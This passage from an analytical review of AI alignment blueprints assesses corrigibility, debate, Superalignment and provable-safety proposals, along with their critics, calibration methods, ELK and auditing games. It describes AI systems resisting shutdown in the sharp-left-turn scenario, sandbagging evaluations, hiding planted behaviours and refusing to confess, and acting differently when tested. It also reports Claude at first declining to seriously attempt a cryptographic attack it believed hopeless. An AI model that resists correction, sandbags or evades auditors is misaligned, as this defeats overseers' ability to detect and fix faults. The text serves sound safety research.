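He had also come to expect that developers would run out of visible faults long before they had fixed the important ones. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, explains this with a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can find, but they need a theory of waves and wear to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will change after it has spent a long time doing research and improving itself. They can train a model on examples of its bad behaviour until the behaviour stops, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test.

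Gillen concludes that this way of building a corrigible AI is "near guaranteed to fail". He imagined many hidden faults and estimated how likely each was, a method he admits is easy to bias. One reader asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem while it was still loyal enough to report it, and another pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted that this might sometimes happen, but thought most such changes would be too quick or too messy to catch. He makes a good case that testing alone isn't enough, but he has much weaker evidence that the approach is almost certain to fail.

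### What is left, and who has tested it

Harms still believes corrigibility is the least hopeless target for a very powerful AI, though he thinks it would almost certainly be wiser not to build one yet. He argues that corrigibility is simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey, and that any other goal mixed in with it would give the AI a reason to resist correction. He also thinks people might recover from building an AI that is almost corrigible, whereas one with almost the right values could be a catastrophe. This last reason is weaker than it was in 2024, since people can recover only from a flaw they notice.

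McCluskey is more hopeful. He guesses that if AI companies followed the plan with the diligence of rocket engineers, the world's chances would be no worse than those of the Apollo programme. He wrote this before Harms's corrections, but he didn't rely on the formula and said he couldn't tell whether it would clarify the idea or confuse people. He also rejects Harms's assumption that one AI would end up controlling all the others, and thinks it would be enough for competent, decent people at the leading companies to agree to share power.

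A later reviewer, commenting below *0. CAST*, argued that the lack of feedback is a fault in how people train and check AI, not in the choice of corrigibility as the goal. That seems right when comparing corrigibility with human values as a goal, because an AI trained to have human values would have the same problem. But the lack of feedback could still make the plan fail.

Experiments could settle some of this, but Harms told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his essays. Potham and Harms had proposed training models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion weights. One of their tests would give a model detailed instructions for dealing with other people, then see whether it put the principal first when a new order contradicted those instructions. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published results from this or any other test of corrigibility as a sole goal.

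Researchers have made more progress with designs that keep other goals, though Harms considered keeping them a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block all changes to its goals without penalty. It chooses its actions by that prediction, without planning for later rewards, so it gains nothing by actually blocking a change. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models whose prompts included it.

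Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), ranks five separate goals, putting deference and access to the off switch ahead of the AI's ordinary task so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Nayebi calls this the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Both designs are evidence against Harms's view that corrigibility has to stand alone, but only in small or idealised settings, whereas Harms worried about an AI capable enough to find ways round such arrangements.

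Harms's warnings about the mathematics were justified, since he later refuted his own formula. The strategy of training for corrigibility alone is untested. He had hedged less about how simple a concept corrigibility was. He had doubts about the basin metaphor from the start, and later decided that it had made the plan look easier than it was.

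## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Seven of the eight blueprints hedged their boldest claim, and someone pointed out a central weakness in each of those seven within about two years. The exception is Hibbard's design, which had neither a hedge on its boldest claim nor such an early critique.

| Case | Boldest claim | Hedge | Key assumption that failed or is untested | Who found the problem, and how soon | Verdict |
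|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating Friendly AI (2001) | The AI could handle every moral question a person could | "Still very tentative" | The AI can tell valid ideas from mistaken ones, though nobody had defined "valid" (untested) | Yudkowsky admitted it in the book; Hibbard pressed it after 2 years | Superseded |
| Hibbard's design (2001) | Designers can build in "unconditional love for all humans" | None on this point | Signs of happiness stay a good guide to happiness (failed for similar rewards) | Yudkowsky, after 5 years | Superseded |
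| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Keeping the AI's goal stable is "relatively straightforward" in theory | Trust no design until it works | A small team can finish the theory first (failed) | Hibbard, after 1 year | Goal untested, plan abandoned |
| Assistance games (2016) | AI of "arbitrary intelligence" can be "provably beneficial" | The 2016 paper promised only "a promising area for research" | The AI's model of people is roughly right (untested in powerful AI) | The authors, in the same paper; Carey, after 1 year | Narrowed |
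| Amplification and debate (2018) | Debate "could resolve AI alignment" | It needs "extensive testing" first | An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument (failed) | Barnes and Christiano, after 2 years | Debate narrowed, amplification abandoned |
| Superalignment (2023) | Four years will be enough for the core problems | "Incredibly ambitious", and might fail | The company will supply the computing power (failed); an AI able to help is safe enough to use (untested) | Leike revealed the first after 10 months; OpenAI had raised the second in 2022 | Programme abandoned, idea untested |
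| Guaranteed safe AI (2022 to 2026) | Proof is "the only path to controllable AGI" | Language models are "far too messy" to verify easily | People can model the world and define safety precisely enough (untested) | Dickson, about a year after the boldest claim | Narrowed |
| Corrigibility as the single goal (2024) | Corrigibility is "a single, intuitive property" | Expect doom even with every precaution | An almost corrigible AI will help to fix its remaining faults (untested) | Gillen and Harms, after 17 months | Formula refuted, strategy untested |

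### Faults that recur

Critics often complain that an argument depends on an undefined term, as various cases did on "valid", "know more", "beneficial", "harmful" and "corrigible". Debate is the clearest exception, since Irving and his co-authors defined every term in their theorem and still ran into obfuscated arguments. Superalignment had a better definition of success than any other case and was vague mainly about how much computing power OpenAI had promised. A writer can leave a word undefined on purpose, as Yudkowsky did, but this becomes dangerous when the AI has to apply the word where nobody can check the result.

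Another suspicion, that people read a theorem about a model as a claim about the world, fits only assistance games and guaranteed safe AI. In both, a slogan or title overstates the result, while the technical work is more careful. Debate also had a theorem, but the paper called such arguments "analogies only". Creating Friendly AI, Hibbard's 2001 design, Superalignment and Harms's proposal had no theorem, and the best-known theorem related to extrapolated volition was an obstacle to it. Critics can make the same mistake with impossibility proofs.

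Idealised human judgement is a more common assumption and has probably done more damage. Different blueprints rely on a programmer who almost never condemns a good policy, a rational owner of the off switch, a debate judge who isn't swayed by rhetoric, or a reviewer who can spot sabotaged research. The weak-to-strong experiments are an exception, because their supervisors were often wrong by design. Guaranteed safe AI is a partial exception, because a program does the checking but people still choose what to prove. Harms said openly that his plan needed a wise principal.

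It was mainly Yudkowsky's two designs and Superalignment that underestimated the effort required. Hibbard's timescale was a century, the 2018 papers set no deadline, and Harms wanted the world to stop making AI more capable. Tegmark and Omohundro were largely right about how soon AI would prove theorems, and ARIA made the opposite mistake by expecting slower progress than it got.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports estimates by Claude and ChatGPT that between about 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work have gone into AI safety since 2001. Similar estimates put two centuries of steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and all the rocketry that led to the Apollo landings at about 3.5 million. The paper's guess is that alignment is 10 to 20% done. That guess rests on other guesses, and nobody knows how much of the past work will apply to superhuman AI. But even the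 most favourable combination, 3,600 person-years and 20%, implies a total of 18,000 person-years, which would take a team of ten people 1,800 years.

The last possible common feature is that few outsiders checked the work. Harms's formula is the only strong example. Outsiders read most of the other blueprints closely, but this didn't always lead to useful checking. The argument over Creating Friendly AI, for example, soon turned to regulation. Outsiders also weren't always the best critics, since people who wanted debate to work found its worst problem. The first part of Superalignment to fail was a company's internal allocation of computers, which no outsider could have checked.

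### The hard part that plans may leave out

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares offered a different diagnosis. He thought the problem was about as hard as mastering a new scientific field, which people have often done, but he was less hopeful because almost nobody was working on the part he considered central.

Soares expects that some AI will eventually become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. He thinks its good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow, and he calls this a "sharp left turn". He compares it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave them hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish for descendants. This worked until humans became clever enough to understand evolution. Even then they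 didn't start wanting as many descendants as possible, and they invented condoms.

Soares's argument depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. Many kinds of training lead an AI to the same accurate ways of thinking, because false beliefs keep producing wrong predictions. No similar pressure leads it to the goals its developers intended. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable, notices that it can achieve more if nobody removes it, and stops letting the characters do so.

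Soares wrote that current approaches "nearly all assume this problem away, or direct their attention elsewhere". This describes some of the eight cases much better than others. An assistance game starts with an AI that already has the right kind of uncertainty, and Harms hoped that training on examples would produce something that lasted. Superalignment tried to avoid a leap by having each generation help align the next. But Yudkowsky expected a leap in both 2001 and 2004 and designed for it. Guaranteed safe AI tries to make the AI's goals irrelevant, since a proof should hold whatever the AI wants. Soares called the search for provable guarantees "silly", and would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

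Paul Christiano, whose plans Soares doubted, answered the same argument from Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He argued that developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent, so it never has to stay aligned through one enormous jump in intelligence without further training. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection, because breeders select for the traits they want. He thought humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both traits across today's range of human ability, though this might break down far beyond that range. He also agreed that an AI learns how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice, so he and Soares disagree largely about how suddenly that difference will matter.

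*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews two other replies. Quintin Pope argues that humans leapt ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas. Language models can already absorb those ideas, so he concludes that no second leap of that kind will come. Beren Millidge argues that people have preferences about things they cannot do. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, and an AI can learn that preference from them.

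The reviewer replies to Pope that progress also requires judging which ideas make sense and building on the good ones. Humans can do this in any subject, but the AI of the time relied on people or a proof-checking program for much of it. On this view, the decisive transition hasn't begun. The reviewer joked that, as of a few hours earlier, AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. OpenAI's long-running model has since disproved one. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so the reviewer's point may still hold for law or military strategy, but it applies less widely than it did.

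The comparison with evolution can support either optimism or pessimism about alignment. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the author understands that evolution steers people through hormones such as oxytocin, yet is happily married with a child. Understanding a motive need not destroy it. But the same author has considered becoming a sperm donor, which would spread more genes, and never did. If AI is similar, it will keep the motives that training gave it, which is good only if those motives are the right ones.

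### Does gradual progress count against Soares?

AI has improved quickly since 2022 but without an obvious leap. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that progress looked steady when he and Epoch AI, a research group, combined many benchmarks into one measure. He expects even an explosion of AI-driven research to take years. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to work on but knows of no compelling argument that it will happen by default.

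How much this counts against Soares depends on how likely smooth progress would have been if he were right. Suppose someone began by giving his leap a 50% chance and was sure that progress would be smooth without one. If they thought a coming leap might well have shown itself by now, and so gave smooth progress a 50% chance even with a leap ahead, they should lower their estimate to 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75). If they put that chance at 90%, because they expected a leap to come with little warning, they should lower their estimate only to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

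Soares's account is closer to the second version. He wrote that most of the evidence he expected to give advance warning had already appeared, and admitted that this was inconvenient. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence, says his claim is about a mechanism that might produce general ability, not just about capabilities having outrun alignment so far. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* similarly describes a future in which improvement stays gradual and predictable until a jump to superintelligence. These positions are coherent, but a theory that predicts the same evidence as its rival until the last moment can't gain much support from that evidence.

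He did say that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he couldn't say which ones and hoped to recognize them when he saw them. AI that contributes to AI research looks like a reasonable candidate, and alignment has not collapsed since AI began doing so. Since he didn't name that threshold in advance, passing it doesn't commit him to changing his mind.

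The claim that alignment will fall behind capabilities has held up better than the claim that it will fail suddenly. Encouragingly, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", and its author, Hubinger, would find it a close call whether to trust the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human. But Shah, who expects capabilities to grow smoothly, thinks a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, is an example. So gradual progress is moderate evidence against a sudden leap in capabilities, but rather weak evidence that alignment will hold in later models.

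### Were the critics better calibrated?

The critics made predictions too, and some of these can now be scored.

| Prediction | Made by | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will probably come from a small group, not a large industry | Yudkowsky | Failed |
| The real problem is conveying the boundaries of categories like "good" | Yudkowsky | Mostly failed for everyday cases |
| Imitating human thought won't produce powerful AI | Yudkowsky | Mostly failed, though training with rewards now adds a good deal |
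| The owners of the largest computers, not researchers, will choose AI's values | Hibbard | Held |
| An AI rewarded for a signal will pursue the signal | Yudkowsky | Held in tests of one training run |
| A small group's complex, untested plan will probably fail | Karnofsky | Held |
| AI will become useful for research before it is catastrophically dangerous | Christiano | Held so far |
| Proof won't soon give strong guarantees against the worst threats | Dickson | Held so far |
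| Governments will seize a small team's successful AI project | Hibbard | Cannot be judged, since no such project succeeded |
| Every known rule for learning values would be fatal in a powerful AI | Yudkowsky | Cannot yet be judged |
| Training for corrigibility is "near guaranteed to fail" | Gillen | Cannot yet be judged |
| Alignment will not survive a sudden gain in capability | Soares | Cannot yet be judged |

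The critics were good at finding flaws but much less good at saying how likely a flaw was to be fatal. One counterexample shows that a design can fail, but to show that failure is almost certain, a critic must also know how often the counterexample arises, and hardly any had evidence about that. The critics' most confident predictions are mostly in the bottom rows of the table.

Christiano made a related complaint about Yudkowsky, whom he called "wildly overconfident" on several points. Refuting one version of an idea doesn't show that future researchers can't find a better one. For this reason, Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was weak evidence that none exists, and the same is true of Harms's failed formula.

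Yudkowsky's wider record includes some badly wrong predictions. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists his early predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. Christiano adds that Yudkowsky wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. But Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked", and someone could just as easily pick successes, such as Yudkowsky's decision to take advanced AI seriously in 2001, when few others did.

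Several of these people were both careful critics and careless authors. Hibbard was right about who would own AI but wrong about smiles. Yudkowsky, who was right about smiles, misjudged how much work his own design would take. They judged other people's ideas better than their own. Critics also have an easier task if most proposals fail. If nine in ten fail, someone who rejects them all without reading them will be right 90% of the time.

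### Learning from human feedback

One proposal from the same period went very differently. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described how to train an AI on a task that nobody can easily write a reward for. A person watches two clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A program learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clip A scores *d* points more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

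1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

so a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The AI trains to raise its score while the person compares new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot had learned to do backflips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed that training an AI on human comparisons of its behavior worked for simulated robots and Atari games, and it had tested the method on both. People judged less than 1% of what the AI did. The paper also reported that when the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons during training, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. OpenAI's summary described a robot hand that seemed to be grasping an object but had only moved between the object and the camera.

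Developers later used the method to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and it became standard practice, but its limits remain. A language model that flatters its users can get good ratings without doing the task well, much as the robot hand did, and people still can't reliably compare two answers they don't understand.

Christiano, Leike and Amodei also helped to write or lead two of the bolder cases, so temperament alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2017 they were describing something they had already made work. The modest proposal, learning from human feedback, became standard because it made AI more useful. Keeping a superhuman AI safe is a harder test, and on that it has done no better than the eight blueprints.

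### What eight prominent cases can support

The modest proposal is also not representative of its kind, since this report includes it only because it caught on. Most modest papers have probably had little influence, and nobody writes their history. The eight blueprints have the opposite bias, because they all attracted detailed criticism.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose researchers publish 100 bold proposals and 100 modest ones, and 20 of each succeed. Critics write at length about 40 of the bold failures but only 2 of the bold successes, because the other successes soon look like ordinary engineering. A historian who studies those 42 cases will conclude that about 95% of bold proposals failed. If the same historian hears only about the modest proposals that became standard, modest proposals will seem to succeed every time, even though both kinds failed 80%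 of the time.

The cases aren't independent. Yudkowsky wrote two of the blueprints and criticised at least three others. Russell contributed to two, Harms works at the institute that Yudkowsky helped to make famous, and Christiano worked on debate and then found its worst flaw. Eight cases from such a small circle provide less information than eight from unconnected researchers. They can show how a blueprint goes wrong, but they aren't a usable basis for estimating how often blueprints fail or judging whether bold claims fail more often than cautious ones.

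This problem affects comparisons within a single case less, because the same people made all the claims at about the same time. Several of the claims that failed early were hardly hedged, such as the promise of computing power at OpenAI and the claim that the mathematics of a stable goal was straightforward. Harms is the counterexample, because his formula failed first even though he had warned about it more than almost anything else in his proposal.

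## How to match confidence to evidence when claiming a solution

People tend to be overconfident about their own projects, even when the work is routine. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. They asked the students when they expected to hand in their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could. The theses actually took 55.5 days on average.

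| What the students assumed | Average prediction | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The 55.5-day figure excludes four students who still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later. The guesses had some value, since students who predicted they would take longer generally did.

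In later experiments, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how they would do the task. They blamed earlier delays on unusual circumstances. Their optimism disappeared when the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the new prediction. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a more formal version called the outside view, in which planners check how long a set of similar past projects took.

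An alignment researcher has no finished project of the same kind to look back on, and eight cases from one small circle are a poor substitute. But parts of a blueprint are ordinary enough to compare with past experience. For example, OpenAI could have checked how often its research teams received the computing power that managers had promised them.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on this research, recommends asking an experienced outsider, who will often be less optimistic and more accurate. Outsiders probably are less optimistic, but in the last experiment by Buehler and colleagues, outside observers overestimated how long other people would take, so pessimistic critics' claims need checking too.

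Training helps forecasters a little. Starting in 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored a tournament in which people gave probabilities for world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. Both training and teamwork improved their Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

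Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts from three years of a forecasting tournament. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points among untrained people working alone, but by only 0.7 among trained people in teams. Forecasts that people called certain came true 84% of the time. People with more years in the tournament or higher self-rated expertise were not better calibrated, so seniority is probably a weak reason to trust a confident author.

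It's unclear how much of this carries over to alignment. Everyone in the tournament was scored, so we can't tell what scoring achieves by itself. The questions also had clear answers and stayed open for 114 days on average, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a particular design would have kept a superintelligence safe. Authors can still forecast smaller matters that will be settled sooner. Harms, for instance, could have given a probability that anyone would test corrigibility as a sole goal within two years.

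### Counting the assumptions

Superalignment needed at least five things to go right. OpenAI had to supply the computing power, AI had to become good enough at research within four years, that AI had to be safe enough to use, people had to be able to check its work, and the work had to finish before someone built something more dangerous. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each part would need about 96%.

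People often miss this because they start from the probability of a single stage and don't adjust far enough, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains in a 1974 passage that the blog Farnam Street reprints. Authors also have to find all the assumptions, and the five recurring faults in the previous section are a sensible place to start.

Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages went well, overlook other routes to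 the same outcome, and avoid giving probabilities like 95%.

The worst example Yudkowsky gave was Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would probably fail. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One participant in the forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time. Kaufman seems right that a single surprising election can't show that the method is biased, but Yudkowsky's point about early successes matters for alignment.

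Suppose alignment is either fairly easy, so that each of the five assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, or hard, so that each has a 65% chance. If both cases are equally likely, each assumption still has an 80% chance overall, but the assumptions now tend to hold or fail together. Suppose also that researchers can repair half of the failures by changing their plans.

| | No repairs | Half of failures repaired |
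|---|---|---|
| Assumptions are independent | 33% | 59% |
| Assumptions hold or fail together | 44% | 63% |

Accounting for the objection can therefore nearly double the answer, but even 63% is well short of the 80% that someone might guess from looking at the assumptions one at a time. Repairs also have to arrive in time, and theorists took five years to find a partial repair for obfuscated arguments in debate. The calculation includes only the assumptions that somebody thought of, and in 2023 probably few people would have listed the computers.

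### Builders and breakers

Authors can try to break their own assumptions before critics do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a game they played at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. A builder proposes a method for training an AI, and a breaker looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would fail.

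Their problem concerns an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each action it could take, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. An action that puts a fake diamond in front of the camera would look fine, but to predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the fake. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions about what the AI knows.

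| The builder's proposal | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened | It may learn to say what a person watching the video would believe, which is the same answer in every easy case |
| Have one person run the vault and try to fool another, and train on the first person's answers | It may learn to reason as well as a person possibly could, and still miss tricks that no person understands |
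| Use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases | The guard's training may discover things faster than science does, so it would still know more than they do |
| Search directly for the picture of the world that lets people predict the video best | That picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the game to outsiders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning entry to handle every counterexample published so far. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. None solved the problem, and ARC moved on to more basic mathematical questions. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who spent a little over a year there explains why they became sceptical of its approach.

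Nobody has tested whether this game makes authors better calibrated. It clearly takes little effort to reject ideas this way, since each round requires some thought and no computing. The game would have suited Harms's formula, which had a sign error that a toy problem eventually exposed. But a failure that the breakers find may be unlikely to occur, and an idea that survives may still have flaws they missed.

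Despite using the game, Christiano and colleagues also made a forecast that is hard to score. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard, and almost any year of competent research would meet one of those two conditions.

### Hunting for planted faults

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an AI usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team train a fault into a model and another team look for it without knowing what it is.

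Marks and others ran a blind game of this kind in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the game harder by including harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms. They gave the auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging (hiding their abilities during tests) and three of which were harmless. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. They were then allowed to train the models for a further 80 hours of auditing, and classified two correctly.

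One set of five models and one team of auditors can't establish a success rate. A larger study, *AuditBench*, gives a better idea. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties in 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. The tool helped far more with models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it than with those that had learned from examples. Most of the benefit disappeared for the most carefully trained models that had learned from examples.

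A developer can use these figures to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit finds 58% of faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.2 × 0.42 ÷ (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or just under 10%. With a 35.5% detection rate, it falls only to 14%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because an investigator with ten guesses will make some wrong ones, and somebody has to check them all.

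Faults that develop on their own may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Still, a measured detection rate is much better evidence than an auditor's confidence. Of the four practices considered here, I expect developers to learn the most about their own tests from this one.

### Proofs and thresholds

A machine-checked proof rules out errors in derivation, but few of the eight blueprints failed because of such errors. A proof checker would have accepted the off-switch theorem and the debate theorem, whose problems lie in their assumptions.

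Formal proof might have helped Harms indirectly. A proof checker can't determine whether a formula is a good definition of power. But if he had tried to prove that the formula always favours an obedient AI, the proof would have failed, because the statement is false. An author can therefore learn something by writing down exactly what a formula is supposed to guarantee, even before anyone proves it.

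Another temptation is to decide what counts as success after seeing the results, as Ought did with its cut-offs. Fixing thresholds in advance guards against this. Taylor and colleagues decided in advance that, to win, the auditors had to be at least 90% sure about each sandbagging model and no more than 50% suspicious of any harmless one, so nobody could later call two out of five a partial win.

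Developers can do the same with releases, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company can keep to a safety bar even when that means giving up a product. The weakness is in measuring danger. Taylor and colleagues point out that many safety plans take effect only when a test shows a model has become dangerous, so a model that sandbags the test would not trigger them.

### What happened to HAWK

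Cryptography is a useful comparison because cryptographers publish their designs so that other people can attack them. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, built to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a US government competition and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

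For a small version of HAWK, the computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, which removes much of the reason to use them.

Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the underlying mathematics could attack a scheme like HAWK, but they hadn't established whether HAWK had one that people could find. The assumption that it didn't was wrong. One of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

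Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls this encouraging because the review process worked and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. Wetmore writes for Entrust, a security company, but the point is fair. Surviving review is evidence for a design only in proportion to how hard capable people, and now capable models, have tried to break it. Most alignment blueprints have faced much less of this testing than HAWK. Since $100,000 is cheap compared with a research programme, authors could start by having an AI look for flaws in their own work.

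Alignment differs from cryptography in several ways, nearly all of them unfavourable to alignment. Cryptographers agree on what it means to break a signature scheme, and they can test an attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Even in cryptography, such a test isn't always possible. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but that attack needs far too much computation to run. Finding it took a week, and checking it took two researchers nearly a month. A claimed flaw in a blueprint for superhuman AI is even harder to check, because the AI doesn't exist.

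Unlike HAWK, an AI may also behave differently when someone is testing it. HAWK's designers could withdraw it without harming anyone because nobody was using it yet, and the competition had other candidates. People already use AI widely, and developers have no well-tested alternative to the methods they rely on.

### The case against caution

All this advice could make researchers too timid to propose anything. When Claude was asked to attack a weakened version of AES, for example, it wouldn't seriously try at first because it was convinced that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. In one message it wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". This belief was tested only because a researcher told it to look for new ideas and kept refusing to let it switch to an easier target. The attack it eventually found is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best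 on that version.

Bold proposals also produce useful mistakes. The 2018 claim about debate was specific enough to fail in a precise way, which gave theorists a problem to work on. Harms's formula was wrong, but because he published it, others who try to define an AI's corrigibility by its effect on human power know one thing to avoid.

A field can benefit from ideas that will probably fail. If 20 groups each publish a design with an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Alignment researchers share too many assumptions for the real figure to be that high, but this is still a reason to publish long shots. One commenter below Yudkowsky's post worried about communities that punish people more for sounding overconfident than underconfident. If alignment becomes such a community, some of those 20 designs will go unpublished. There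 seems to be no good evidence on whether this is happening.

Well-calibrated claims can still be confident. The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes empty hedging as well as overconfidence. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 each time. Someone who says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.18, which is far better. Someone who says 90% but is right only six times in ten averages 0.66, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

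A researcher can propose even a very strange design and give it a 5% chance of working. But readers, particularly newcomers choosing what to work on, need to know whether the author means "this would solve the problem" or "this is the best lead I have".

### Rewriting "provably beneficial"

Russell claimed in 2019 that uncertainty about human preferences is crucial to building "AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans". This claim is a good one to practise on because much of the evidence against it was already public. The percentages below are invented, and each is conditional on the assumptions above it being true.

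| Key assumption | What people knew by 2019 | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model of people is roughly right | Simulated robots with features missing from their models disobeyed too much | 50% |
| People judge well enough to be worth consulting | The off-switch theorem needs this, and real people make mistakes | 80% |
| The AI goes on needing to consult them | The original paper warned that it might learn what it needs in other ways | 50% |
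| Developers can build it on a useful scale | Computers could solve these games only in tiny worlds | 60% |

These multiply to 12%. Allowing for repairs, and for the chance that the assumptions hold or fail together, an author might reasonably say 20%. A calibrated version of the claim could then read:

> We have proved that in a game with a single decision, a robot that is unsure what a person wants does at least as well by letting her switch it off as by preventing her, provided that she never misjudges its plan. This can also fail if the robot's model of her is wrong or if it can learn what she wants another way. So far we can solve such games only in very small worlds. We think there is about a 20% chance that this approach will be enough to keep AI beneficial at any level of intelligence. We give a 70% chance that by the end of 2025 someone will use it to build an assistant that people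 prefer to one trained by imitation, and a 50% chance that by then someone will show that such an assistant accepts shutdown more reliably.

This claim is longer but still bold, since a 20% chance of solving a problem this important would justify a lot of work. Readers can also check its forecasts. The one about the assistant would have come true with AssistanceZero in 2025, but the one about shutdown would have failed, because nobody seems to have run the test.
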